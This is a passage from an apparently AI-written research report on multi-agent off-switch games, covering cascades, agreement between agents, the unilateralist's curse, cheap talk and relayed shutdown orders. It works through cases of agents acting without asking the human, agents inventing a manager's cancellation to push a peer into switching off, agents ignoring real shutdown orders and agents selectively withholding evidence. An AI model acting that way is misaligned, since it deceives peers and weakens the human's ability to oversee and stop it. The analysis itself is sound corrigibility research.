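The human's attention may also change. If she tires after her first decision and her β rises from 1 to 2, an approval she gave while alert is stronger evidence than a shutdown she might order while tired, so the next agent acts after a single approval. If her β instead fell below 0.5, agents with a lead of two would start asking again, because her new answer would be stronger evidence than both earlier ones combined. A human who knows how the agents learn therefore has good reason to take extra care over her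 first few decisions. If her β is 0.5 for all of them, the chance that the group settles on an action worth −1 falls from 12% to 2%.

### What it takes to break a cascade

Cascades of the original kind are fragile because they rest on so little evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a public signal slightly weaker than one person's private signal can make people use their own information again, even if millions have followed the crowd. Occasional public signals also make the crowd more likely to be right in the long run. With private signals that are 75% accurate, the chance that the crowd is right by the thousandth person rises from 81% to 86% with an average of one public signal per thousand people, and to 98% with ten. A complaint from the human could serve as a public signal for agents that have stopped asking. If it is as informative as one shutdown, it reduces a lead from two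 to one, and agents that break ties by waiting will ask her again.

Private evidence can also break a cascade if it is strong enough. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) studies rational people who decide in turn and may have different preferences. It distinguishes bounded from unbounded signals. As the survey explains, signals are bounded if private evidence can never make anyone more than, say, 90% sure. Then, once the crowd's choices outweigh the strongest possible signal, nobody has a reason to depart from them, and the crowd can be wrong forever. If signals are unbounded, someone will sooner or later have evidence strong enough to outweigh any number of earlier choices. When people want the same thing, the crowd then eventually settles on the right choice, though this can take a very long time.

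In the off-switch game, when approvals lead shutdowns by two, an agent asks the human again only if its private doubts weigh at least as much as one shutdown. If no agent can have doubts that strong, nobody asks again. If some agents occasionally do, their questions lead to new decisions that everyone can see. Agents should ask less often as the group learns the answer, so unbounded private evidence does more to protect the group from permanent error than to keep agents asking.

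This offers limited comfort for two reasons. First, *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* attributes economists' emphasis on signals alone to their use of models with only two possible states of the world. An action can be worth many different amounts to a human, so preferences and information may have to be considered together. Second, the survey finds that even with unbounded signals, learning stops if everyone has to pay at least some small amount for private evidence. Eventually the crowd is so likely to be right that nobody thinks another signal is worth buying. For an off-switch agent, the risk of a mistaken answer plays the role of that payment whenever it asks.

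Smith and Sørensen also found another outcome besides cascades and successful learning, which they call confounded learning. When people have different preferences, their choices may stay split between two options forever, and no one can draw a decisive lesson from the history of choices. Something similar could happen if agents saw the human's decisions without their context. Suppose half of the agents want to run a script on laptops and half on servers, and the human wants it on only one of the two. If she is equally reliable in both cases and observers can't see which type of machine each request was for, they see her approve half of the requests whichever type she prefers. A new agent would learn nothing about her preference from a thousand of her decisions, so it would have as much reason to ask her as the first agent did.

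## What if the agents disagree about what the human wants?

Two agents may disagree because they have seen different evidence or because they started from different priors. An agent that has read a customer survey can show it to a peer that hasn't. But if both have seen all the available evidence and still disagree, they have no more evidence to share. The earlier pooling examples assumed a common prior, so the agents in them could differ only in their evidence. The published advertising example leaves out why its two agents disagree, so we can't tell whether messages could help them.

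Unless a source is named, the calculations below are new and are not published results.

### Why agents with a common prior cannot openly disagree

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior and their estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates are equal, even if their evidence is quite different.

To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that agent 1 puts the probability of some event at 70%. The agents' common knowledge leaves a set of situations open, and agent 1's private information divides these situations into groups. Agent 1 must arrive at 70% in every group, since otherwise its estimate would not be common knowledge. The average over all the groups is therefore also 70%, and this average is the prior probability of the event given everything that is common knowledge. By the same argument, agent 2's estimate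 equals that probability.

Two agents can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Aumann shows this with an example that has four equally likely cases. In our adaptation, an action is good for the human in cases 1 and 4 and bad in cases 2 and 3. Agent 1 learns only whether the case is among the first two or the last two. Agent 2 learns only whether it is case 4. If the truth is case 1, agent 1 thinks the action has a 50% chance of being good and agent 2 thinks 33%. Each can work out the other's estimate, but agent 2 cannot rule out case 3, in which agent 1 would not know whether agent 2's estimate was 33% or 100%.

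The agents can resolve this by taking turns to report their estimates:

1. Agent 1 reports 50%. It would report this in any of the four cases, so agent 2 learns nothing.
2. Agent 2 reports 33%, which rules out case 4.
3. Agent 1 reports 50% again. In case 3 it would now be certain that the action was bad, so this rules out case 3.
4. Agent 2 is left with cases 1 and 2, and it changes its estimate to 50%.

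Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that two agents who keep telling each other their estimates will always end up agreeing if they have a common prior and each has a finite number of possible observations. But they also show how to construct examples in which both agents repeat the same conflicting estimates any number of times and then suddenly agree.

A human who reads the agents' messages may therefore be unable to tell whether their disagreement comes from different priors. Even a long deadlock does not prove that it does. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that almost any finite series of conflicting estimates could be the start of a conversation between two rational agents with a common prior. The only exception is a series in which one agent claims to be certain and the other does not immediately agree.

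The time needed to reach approximate agreement is more predictable. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) cites a result by Scott Aaronson for two agents with a common prior. They can agree within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after exchanging at most on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however many possible states of the world there are. For agreement within 0.1 with 90% probability, the limit is 1,000 messages times some constant.

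### Agreement can hide what the agents know

Agents can agree without having pooled their evidence. A LessWrong review of the 1982 paper, also called *We Can't Disagree Forever*, gives the example of two people who each secretly roll a fair die and want to know whether the results match. Both put the chance at 1/6 before and after rolling, whatever they roll. Repeating their estimates will never teach them anything, but they could settle the question by telling each other what they rolled. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that such cases are rare. If the dice are even slightly uneven in the right way, each person's estimate reveals their roll.

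A second example from the review has consequences for waiting. A coin favours either heads or tails, with equal probability, and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Someone flips it twice. Each of two agents sees one of the flips, chosen at random, and doesn't know which one the other saw. If both see heads, each is 90% sure that the coin favours heads. When the first agent reports this, the second becomes 94% sure, because they may have seen different flips.

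Suppose an action is good if the coin favours heads. With the payoffs and human error rates of the earlier pooling example, an agent should act only if it is more than about 93% sure the action is good. Either agent alone would wait, but after exchanging estimates they act. If they had instead told each other which flip they saw, there is a 55% chance they would have found it was the same one, in which case they would have stayed at 90% and waited.

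Aumann describes a similar difficulty. Two people initially consider every frequency of heads equally likely for a coin. One sees a single toss land heads and the other sees a single toss land tails, so their estimates of the chance that the next toss lands heads are 2/3 and 1/3. If each knows that the other saw one toss, they settle on 1/2 after a single exchange. But someone who saw three heads and one tail would also say 2/3. If neither knows how many tosses the other saw, they cannot tell how much weight the other's estimate deserves, and they may need several more rounds.

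### What the advertising agents can learn from each other

In the advertising example, campaign 1 has a 68% chance of being profitable under agent 1's belief and a 32% chance under agent 2's. Since Agrawal and colleagues make these beliefs common knowledge, Aumann's theorem implies that the agents cannot share a prior, at least if each knows that the other reasons correctly.

We can change the example so that the agents disagree. Suppose both start with a flat prior, and each receives its own independent signal about each campaign, with an error variance of 1. Each agent's signals are 0.48 for its own campaign and −0.48 for the other agent's. Before they talk, their beliefs have the same means and variances as in the published example, but neither agent knows what the other believes.

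If they then exchange estimates, one round is enough, because with a flat prior each estimate is the signal itself. The two signals about each campaign cancel out, so both campaigns now have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5. The expected payoffs below use the same 40/60 budget and β = 1. Each cell has one number because the agents now have the same beliefs.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
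|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Agent 1 waits | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Agent 1 switches off | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

Waiting is now agent 1's best reply in every column and agent 2's best reply in every row. Each agent prefers to wait even if the other acts, so neither has a reason to pre-empt the other any more. Both agents waiting is the only equilibrium, and the pair is group corrigible.

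The marginal contribution principle gives the same answer when a peer acts. If campaign 2 is going ahead, agent 1 expects its own launch to add 0 instead of 0.38, so it would wait whatever the limit for waiting is.

The exchange also lowers the value both agents expect from waiting together, from about 0.4 to 0.16. Each agent had expected the manager to choose that agent's promising campaign, but neither campaign looks promising any more.

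The result does not require a flat prior. With any common normal prior centred on zero that leads to the same individual beliefs, the signals still cancel out and the pooled variance is higher than 0.5, which makes waiting for the manager more valuable if the other agent acts.

The cancellation matters, though. If agent 2's signal about campaign 1 had been 0.1 instead of −0.48, the pooled estimate for that campaign would be 0.29. This is above the limit for an agent on its own, which falls to 0.25 after pooling, so agent 1 would launch its campaign even if agent 2 were switched off.

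### When the priors themselves differ

Aumann's theorem implies that the advertising agents in the published example have different priors. If so, exchanging estimates achieves nothing, because each agent already knows the other's estimate and has decided that it is no reason to change its own.

Whether rational agents could end up in this position is controversial. The economist John Harsanyi held that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann admits that his theorem might count as evidence against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions often disagree openly. But he doesn't consider the evidence conclusive, since each may suspect the other of a systematic bias. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* does not assume a common prior, on the grounds that we cannot expect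 an AI system to share one with every human on every task. The same doubt applies to two agents trained by different companies on different data.

New evidence might seem to be the cure, since people with different priors usually move closer together as they learn the same facts. In the advertising example this does happen, but it doesn't make both agents willing to wait. Suppose that 0.48 and −0.48 are the means of their priors, and both agents then read the same n reports on each campaign. Each report gives the campaign's value plus an independent error with variance 1. Let D be the sum of the reported values for campaign 1 minus the sum for campaign 2. From the marginal contribution principle:

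- If agent 2 acts, agent 1 weakly prefers to wait only if D is between −1.36 and −0.56.
- If agent 1 acts, agent 2 weakly prefers to wait only if D is between 0.36 and 1.56.

These ranges do not overlap, so no set of reports can make both agents willing to wait when the other acts. If D is between −0.56 and 0.36, both agents acting is still an equilibrium.

Neither condition depends on the number of reports. After nine evenly balanced reports on each campaign, the agents' estimates of each campaign's value differ by only about 0.1, instead of 0.96, but their variance and the limit for waiting have fallen by the same factor of ten. Their remaining disagreement is still large compared with their uncertainty. If one campaign is better, enough reports will show it, but by then the agents will have little reason to ask the manager.

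Even this assumes that the agents interpret the reports in the same way and pass them on honestly, and agents that disagree may have a reason to be dishonest. If the manager calls a campaign "brave", one agent may take it as praise and the other as a warning, so the shared evidence moves their beliefs about what the manager wants further apart.

### An action that any agent can take

In the advertising example, each agent controls its own campaign. Disagreement has a different effect if every agent can take the same action, such as publishing a document that all of them hold. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies this situation. In one example, a group of scientists has accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think that publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions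 it at a conference, and the details soon spread.

In their model, N agents each estimate the value of an initiative. Every estimate is the true value plus an independent error, and an agent goes ahead if its estimate is positive. If the initiative is harmful and each agent has a probability p of mistakenly thinking it good, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

The probability that at least one agent goes ahead rises towards 1 as the number of agents, N, grows. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a variance of 1, a single agent goes ahead 16% of the time, and at least one of four does so about half of the time. The group is biased towards action because the most optimistic agent decides, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. This happens even though no agent in the model is selfish and no individual estimate is biased.

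An off-switch agent is more cautious than the agents in this model, because it acts without asking only if its estimate of the action's value exceeds a limit. With a flat prior, an error variance of 1 and β = 1, that limit is 0.5. If the action's true value is −0.3, one agent acts without asking 21% of the time, and at least one of five does so about 70% of the time. If the agents acted on any positive estimate, at least one of five would act 91% of the time, so the option of asking the human helps, but not nearly enough.

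A more reliable human reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If β = 0.25, the limit rises to 2, and at least one of five agents acts only 5% of the time. With a hundred agents, the figure is 66%. The agents that wait don't protect her, because it is too late for her to refuse one agent's request if another has already acted.

The same problem arises in reverse when any one agent can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues mention the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, each of which can veto a resolution. In the off-switch game, suppose an action worth 0.3 needs all five agents to take part, and any of them can scrap it for good. By symmetry, there is a 70% chance that at least one will scrap it without asking the human.

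### Sharing, adjusting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" and describe three ways to follow it. Under this principle, people who act for the common good should become less likely to act alone, by just enough to remove the group's bias.

The agents could share their data and reasoning, but this may be slow, and they may not know who the other agents are. Sometimes the information is dangerous to share. People may still disagree after sharing everything, as agents with different priors would.

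If the agents cannot communicate, they can still adjust for the fact that an agent's decision to act makes a difference only if nobody else acts. Each agent should estimate the action's value assuming that all the others have decided against it. Careful bidders at an auction bid less than their own estimate for a similar reason, since winning suggests that they have overestimated the item. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold when the true value and the errors are all normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Agents should act only on estimates above 0.54 if there are two of them and above 1 if there are four. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could make this adjustment reliably. Software might be able to do the arithmetic, but it would still need to know how many other agents there were and whether their errors were independent.

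Finally, an agent can keep its own opinion but let someone else decide, which Bostrom and colleagues describe as "comply in action, defy in thought." Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, removes the bias towards action. Bostrom and colleagues prefer existing laws and institutions where these work, and otherwise a majority vote. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety together, and the pause held until a conference the following year produced guidelines.

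When five independent agents face an action worth −0.3, one option is to vote. Each agent favours acting if its own estimate is above 0.5, and the group leaves the decision to the human unless at least three agents favour acting.

| Who decides | Chance that the group acts without asking |
|---|---|
| Each agent for itself | 70% |
| One chosen agent | 21% |
| All five, after pooling their evidence | 19% |
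| A majority vote | 7% |

The vote looks best here partly because it makes the group cautious about everything. If the action were worth 0.3, the majority would approve it only 35% of the time, while the pooled group would act 67% of the time. This caution matters less when a human is present, because the human can still approve actions that the majority does not.

Voting also works when the agents have different priors, because it doesn't require them to agree. But someone has to decide who votes. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries that could each alter the climate. Four promise to respect a vote, but the fifth intends to go ahead regardless, so giving it a vote seems unfair. They also ask whether the vote should include everyone the decision affects, even those who could not carry it out. When the agents are assistants that serve one human, she is the person affected, and in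 the off-switch game she also knows the action's value. Leaving the decision to her is a form of the deference that Bostrom and colleagues recommend. However, with β = 1 she would approve the action worth −0.3 about 43% of the time.

### The dissenter who is right

A rule against acting alone also restrains people who are right when everyone else is wrong. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably opposed a leak, so he would have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among them and followed the result. Bostrom and colleagues reply that many outsiders might have voted for publication, and that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. They also accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past, when strong pressure to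 conform kept it rare, but they argue this would not show that the bias toward acting alone is harmless where such pressure is weak.

The LessWrong post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* is more favorable to dissent. It lists people who did good by defying those around them, including Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. It argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ideas already hold most people back, and that a general principle of conformity would add to these obstacles. It recommends arguing about an action's specific harms instead.

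In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory but thinks society often manages the problem well. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later tests exist to catch the dangers. Similarly, most new businesses fail, but society benefits when people try. He considers the curse most serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three. His argument suggests that agents need a rule against acting alone mainly where the human could not reverse the result.

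A commenter on the LessWrong post argues that if 90% of a population take their opinion from the same guru, their majority reflects only one judgement. Likewise, if four of the five agents in the earlier vote were copies that always made the same error, the majority would act 21% of the time instead of 7%, which is no better than letting one agent decide. The commenter wants people to form their own views but use many views to choose important actions.

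How much a group loses by overruling a dissenter depends on how it reaches its decision. Suppose four agents estimate an action's value at 0.6, each with an error variance of 1, while a fifth has better evidence and estimates −0.5 with an error variance of 0.04. If they vote, the group acts by four to one. If they pool their evidence, the fifth agent's estimate gets 25 times the weight of each of the others, the pooled estimate is −0.35, and the group switches itself off. Pooling evidence can therefore let a well-informed dissenter prevail when a vote would overrule it, provided the others believe its evidence is as good as it claims.

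In the off-switch game, a dissenter that cannot persuade its peers can ask the human instead of obeying them or acting alone. A conformity principle for assistants could therefore restrict acting and scrapping while still allowing questions. However, asking the human is only as useful as her judgement. If the other agents wrongly want to drop an action worth 0.3 and β = 1, she will side with the dissenter only 57% of the time.

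## Can messages get agents to wait together, and can the messages be believed?

Agents can agree about what the human wants and still fail to wait for her, because each expects the other to act. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term miscoordination for agents that fail to cooperate despite sharing a goal. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that messages could help agents settle on waiting if designers can prevent the agents from deceiving each other.

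Their plot for the 40/60 advertising budget includes a region of beliefs where both agents waiting is an equilibrium and so is both agents acting. For example, suppose each agent expects 0.35 from its own campaign and −0.35 from the other, instead of 0.48 and −0.48. The table gives agent 1's expected payoff, then agent 2's, and omits switching off, which is never the best reply here. The calculations below are new unless a source is named.

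| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.07, 0.07 | 0.33, 0.05 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.12, 0.30 | 0.35, 0.36 |

Both agents would much rather wait together than act together, but each should wait only if it is confident enough that the other will. Agent 1 needs to be about 70% sure and agent 2 about 27% sure, and nothing in the game itself gives them this confidence.

### A promise to wait

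The effect of a message is easier to see when the agents have the same beliefs. Suppose two agents are replacing a firm's customer database overnight. One moves the records and the other adapts the website to the new format. The owner is asleep, so an agent that waits does nothing until morning. If both wait, she can check the whole change first, which is worth 4. If both act, the change goes through unchecked, which is worth 3. If only one acts, the website is broken all night, which is worth 0.

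| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | 3 | 0 |
| Agent 1 waits | 0 | 4 |

If an agent thinks its peer will wait with probability q, it expects 4q from waiting and 3(1 − q) from acting, so it should wait if q is at least 3/7, or about 43%. The agents are in equilibrium if both wait or both act. In a third equilibrium, each agent waits with probability 3/7 and earns only about 1.7 on average. The delay matters because an agent would lose nothing by waiting for an owner who answered immediately and never made mistakes.

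Now suppose agent 1 sends the message "I will wait" before either agent moves. The message is cheap talk, so agent 1 could still act. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) defines a general version of this setup, in which all the agents learn their private information, send messages at the same time, and then act.

Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for whether to believe a statement like this:

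- A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep its word once the listener believed it. If agent 2 believes the promise, it will wait, and agent 1 then gets 4 by waiting and 0 by acting.
- A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. If agent 1 planned to act, it would want agent 2 to act too, so it would have no reason to promise to wait.

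The promise passes both tests, so agent 2 has good reason to believe it. Farrell and Rabin describe two colleagues who want to eat together in a town with three good restaurants and a worse one at the railway station. Without talking, they might both go to the station because it is the obvious meeting place. If they can talk first, one sentence is enough to get them to a good restaurant. Agents that have always acted without asking could break that habit in the same way.

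In theory, talk can always fail. If agent 2 ignores everything agent 1 says, agent 1 might as well send random messages, and then agent 2 is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd when the players share a language and have no reason to lie. But software agents may share less of a language than people do. If one agent uses "wait" to mean "wait for the owner" and another uses it to mean "wait ten minutes", an honest promise to wait could still leave the website broken.

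### A visible first move

Agrawal and colleagues also suggest that an agent could move first and show that it is willing to wait. In the database example, moving first makes the promise unnecessary. Agent 2 will copy agent 1's move if it can see it, so agent 1 is choosing between 4 and 3.

A first move can even work where a promise can't. In the published advertising example, with estimates of 0.48 and −0.48, a promise from agent 1 is not self-committing, because agent 1 would still rather launch its campaign if agent 2 waited. But suppose one agent moves first, cannot change its mind, and knows that the other will see its move:

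- If agent 1 moves first and waits, agent 2's best reply is to wait, and agent 1 expects 0.39. If agent 1 acts, agent 2 acts too, and agent 1 expects −0.10. Agent 1 therefore waits, and so does agent 2.
- If agent 2 moves first and waits, agent 1 acts, and agent 2 expects only 0.03. If agent 2 acts, agent 1 also acts, and agent 2 expects 0.10. Agent 2 therefore acts, and so does agent 1.

Switching off first would leave either agent with only 0.01. The order of moves therefore determines whether the manager gets to make any decisions, even though the agents' beliefs and the payoffs are the same in both cases.

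An agent can usually stop waiting, though it cannot take back an action. Once agent 2 has waited, agent 1 would still gain 0.02 by launching its campaign before the manager replies. Waiting first therefore works only if agent 1 gives up the ability to launch, for instance by handing the manager its only password for the advertising account.

### Aumann's objection

In 1990, Robert Aumann argued that even an agreement to play an equilibrium may give the players no information. His example is the stag hunt. Two hunters each get 9 if they both hunt a stag and 7 if they both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. A hunter who plans to catch rabbits still wants the other to hunt the stag, because 8 is better than 7, so either hunter would say "I will hunt the stag" whatever they planned to do. The promise is therefore not self-signalling, although it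 is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt the stag does best by hunting it too.

Farrell and Rabin accepted the logic but suspected talking would help anyway. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with students in Barcelona, who played three versions of the game for money. Depending on the version, a player needed to be 67%, 83% or 88% sure that the other would cooperate for cooperating to earn more on average. Without messages, pairs reached the better outcome 13% to 21% of the time. When one player could first send a written statement of their intended move, pairs reached it 86% of the time.

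In a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always pays more, 79% of the students who sent messages promised to cooperate but kept only 12% of those promises, so they did not simply feel bound by what they had written. The order of events also mattered, as the results were much closer to Aumann's prediction when senders had to choose their move before writing the message. An earlier experiment by Clark and others, which Charness describes, was less encouraging. Both players could send messages, and they promised to cooperate 81% of the time but did so only 42% of the time, compared with 19% when they could not communicate. The researchers concluded in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?* that agreements are fragile when each player strictly prefers the other to make a particular choice.

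Aumann's objection doesn't apply to two agents with a common payoff and the same beliefs. Suppose that both acting and both waiting are equilibria, and that neither involves a tie. If both agents plan to act, a switch to waiting by either one lowers the payoff, and because they share beliefs, both expect the same loss. An agent that plans to act therefore doesn't want the other to wait, and has no reason to falsely promise to wait itself.

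This argument fails when the agents have different beliefs. In the example with estimates of 0.35 and −0.35, suppose agent 1 plans to launch its campaign. It expects 0.33 if agent 2 waits and −0.07 if agent 2 acts, so it wants agent 2 to believe that agent 1 will wait. Agent 2 has the same motive when it plans to launch, because it expects 0.30 if agent 1 waits and 0.07 if agent 1 acts. Both agents' promises to wait are self-committing but not self-signalling, as in the stag hunt. The agents receive the same true payoff, but each decides whether to lie using its own estimate of that payoff.

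Promises may still help these two agents, as they helped the students. Agent 2 would wait even if it thought agent 1's promise was more likely false than true, but agent 1 would need considerably more trust in agent 2's promise before it would wait.

### A shutdown order that may not arrive

Agents may also need messages in order to stop together. Suppose the human sends a shutdown order to agent 1, and agent 1 relays it to agent 2 over a connection that sometimes loses messages. This resembles the coordinated attack problem. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), Jim Gray formalised that problem in 1978, and it was the first problem in distributed computing that researchers proved unsolvable.

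In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) describe two generals camped on opposite hills. They will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy might capture. General A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn. If it arrives, B knows about the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows, so B sends a confirmation. But B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived. Each delivered message adds only one more level of "A knows that B knows", and the generals would need infinitely many levels to have common knowledge.

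No exchange of messages can solve the problem. Suppose some plans guarantee a joint attack after a certain number of messages, and take the one that needs the fewest. Whoever sends the last message must attack without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals never attack separately, the other general must attack even if it doesn't arrive. The last message is therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the plan needs the fewest messages. That leaves only a plan with no messages, in which B can't know that A wants to attack.

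Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, studied a related problem with payoffs and probabilities. One player learns that a risky joint move has become worthwhile, and the players' computers then automatically confirm each other's messages until one fails to arrive. Even after many confirmations, the players might not make the move. A player whose last message got no reply thinks it slightly more likely that the message was lost than that the reply was. If the other player would not take the risk after one fewer message, this player should not take it either, and the same reasoning applies to each further message, starting from the first. *Faulty Communication* finds that this failure also occurs with more realistic timing and with more than two players.

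Despite these results, off-switch agents may still be able to rely on a relayed shutdown order, because they maximise an average payoff and so can accept a small risk of failure. The generals want a guarantee. Halpern (2018), in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, explains that computer scientists treat the generals as a team with identical utilities and deliberately ignore how likely the messenger is to arrive, because such probabilities are often hard to estimate. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, likewise describe common knowledge as necessary for perfect coordination.

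Suppose that when the human gives the order, both agents stopping is worth 4, both continuing is worth 3, and only one stopping is worth 0. Agent 1 has received the order, and its message to agent 2 fails to arrive with probability ε. In the simplest plan, agent 1 stops at once and agent 2 stops if it gets the message. This plan is worth 4(1 − ε) on average, which is more than the 3 they get if both ignore the order, as long as ε is below 25%. If 1% of messages fail, the plan is worth 3.96.

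Asking for a confirmation makes this plan worse. If agent 1 stops only after agent 2 confirms, a missing confirmation leaves agent 2 stopped while agent 1 continues. The plan is then worth

4(1 − ε)² + 3ε,

which is below 4(1 − ε) whenever ε is between 0 and 25%. If 10% of messages fail, the value falls from 3.60 to 3.54. It would be better for agent 1 to repeat the order. If it sends three copies and their failures are independent, all three fail only 0.1% of the time, and the plan is worth 3.996.

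Rubinstein's chain of reasoning also fails in this example. If 1% of messages fail, an agent that receives no reply still gives a 49.7% chance that its message arrived. It needs only 43% confidence that its peer will stop, so it can stop too. The required confidence is always below 50% if the two mismatches are equally bad, because stopping together is worth more than continuing together. But if a mismatch is worse, messages must be more reliable. If one agent stopping alone were worth −100, the agents could rely on a single relayed message only if it failed less than about 1% of the time.

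More generally, the best joint plan is an equilibrium here for the same reason as in the File Deletion Game, so neither agent can improve on it by abandoning its part. But ignoring relayed orders can also be an equilibrium. If agent 2 ignores them, agent 1 only causes a mismatch by stopping. Unreliable messages do less damage here than in Rubinstein's game, but the agents still must settle on the right equilibrium.

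Many shutdowns also don't need to be simultaneous. If the total value is the sum of the values of each agent's actions, each agent should stop as soon as it hears the order, whatever the other does. An agent that misses the message will run for longer, but the other still has no reason to continue. Halpern and Moses show that many practical systems can attain weaker forms of common knowledge, including one suited to agents that only need to coordinate eventually. The human could keep repeating the order until both agents had stopped.

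### Lies between agents with the same goal

The message failures discussed so far were accidental, but an agent may also send false messages. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied how much an informed sender can tell a receiver through cheap talk when the two want somewhat different things.

In their best-known example, the sender knows a number t, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to t, while the sender wants the action to be t + b, where b is the sender's bias and is known to both players. Each loses the square of the distance between the action chosen and the one they wanted. If the receiver believed precise claims, the sender would exaggerate by b, so precise claims cannot be credible.

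The receiver can believe vague claims. Suppose b = 0.1 and the sender can say only "low" or "high". If the receiver takes "low" to mean that t is below 0.3, its best action is 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". When t is exactly 0.3, the sender wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two actions. For smaller values of t, it prefers to say "low", and for larger values it prefers to say "high". The sender tells the truth because its only possible lie would move the action further from the one it wants.

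At most N distinct messages can be credible, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

| Sender's bias | Credible messages |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 |

A sender with a bias of 1/4 or more cannot inform the receiver at all, because it sends the same message whatever it knows. More generally, Farrell and Rabin explain that cheap talk becomes less precise as the sender's bias grows.

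Agents with a common payoff and a common prior have no such bias. But agents with different priors can behave as if they wanted different things. Suppose their priors about an action's value are normal with means m₁ and m₂ and the same variance τ², and agent 1 receives evidence with an error variance of s². If agent 1 reports the evidence honestly and agent 2 believes it, agent 1's estimate will still exceed agent 2's by

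(m₁ − m₂) × s² / (s² + τ²).

Agent 1 would like to remove this difference by exaggerating, because it believes that its own estimate is the right one. In the advertising example, agent 1's prior mean for campaign 2 would be −0.48 and agent 2's would be 0.48. If both variances equal 1, agent 1 wants agent 2's estimate to be 0.48 lower than an honest report would make it. If the evidence were nine times as precise, the difference would be about 0.1. Good evidence therefore reduces the temptation to lie, because the priors matter less. (These numbers are not directly comparable with the limit of 1/4, which applies when t is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.)

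In the published example, each agent has a strong motive to deceive the other. Agent 1 expects −0.10 if both agents act, but 0.49 if it waits and agent 2 switches itself off. It would therefore like agent 2 to scrap its campaign, and could try to persuade it by claiming that customers hate the campaign or that the manager has cancelled it. Agent 1 would have no selfish reason to lie, since it expects the lie to make the manager better off by 0.59 and would then leave its own campaign for her to decide. Agent 2 has a similar motive, because it expects 0.10 if both act and 0.49 if it waits while agent 1 switches itself off.

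Agent 2 knows what agent 1 believes, so it has reason to distrust such a message. The second danger is that agent 2 may therefore ignore a real shutdown order. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the manager has cancelled campaign 2, and that agent 1 always reports a real cancellation. If agent 1 also invents a cancellation half the time when there is none, agent 2 should think a reported cancellation has only an 18% chance of being real. If agent 1 always reports a cancellation, the message carries no information and the chance stays at 10%.

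### Evidence that an agent cannot fake

Attaching proof can make a message more believable. If the manager signs her orders digitally and agent 2 can check her signature, agent 1 can no longer invent a cancellation. It can still fail to pass one on, or pass on an old order she has since withdrawn, so the signed order should also include when it was issued and what it covers.

An agent that can prove what it knows will sometimes reveal even what it would prefer to hide. Suppose agent 1 has a customer survey that gives campaign 2 a score from 1 to 5, with every score equally likely. It wants agent 2 to think the score is low. It can withhold the survey but not alter it. If the score is 1, it will show the survey. Agent 2 will then take silence to mean that the score is at least 2, so agent 1 will do better to show a 2 as well. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then a 4, so silence would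 reveal a 5. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published versions of this argument in 1981.

The argument requires agent 2 to know that the survey exists. If there is only a 50% chance that agent 1 has a survey, agent 1 can show scores of 1, 2 and 3 and hide scores of 4 and 5. Agent 2 then estimates a score of about 3.4 when agent 1 says nothing, lower than the scores agent 1 is hiding. An agent with access to hundreds of customer comments could also choose which ones to show. A list of everything that agent had read would help agent 2 more than proof that each comment was genuine.

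Agents can prove what a document says more easily than what they believe. Agent 1 can show agent 2 a survey, but it can't prove that it really interprets a vague remark by the manager as criticism.

### Comparing several senders

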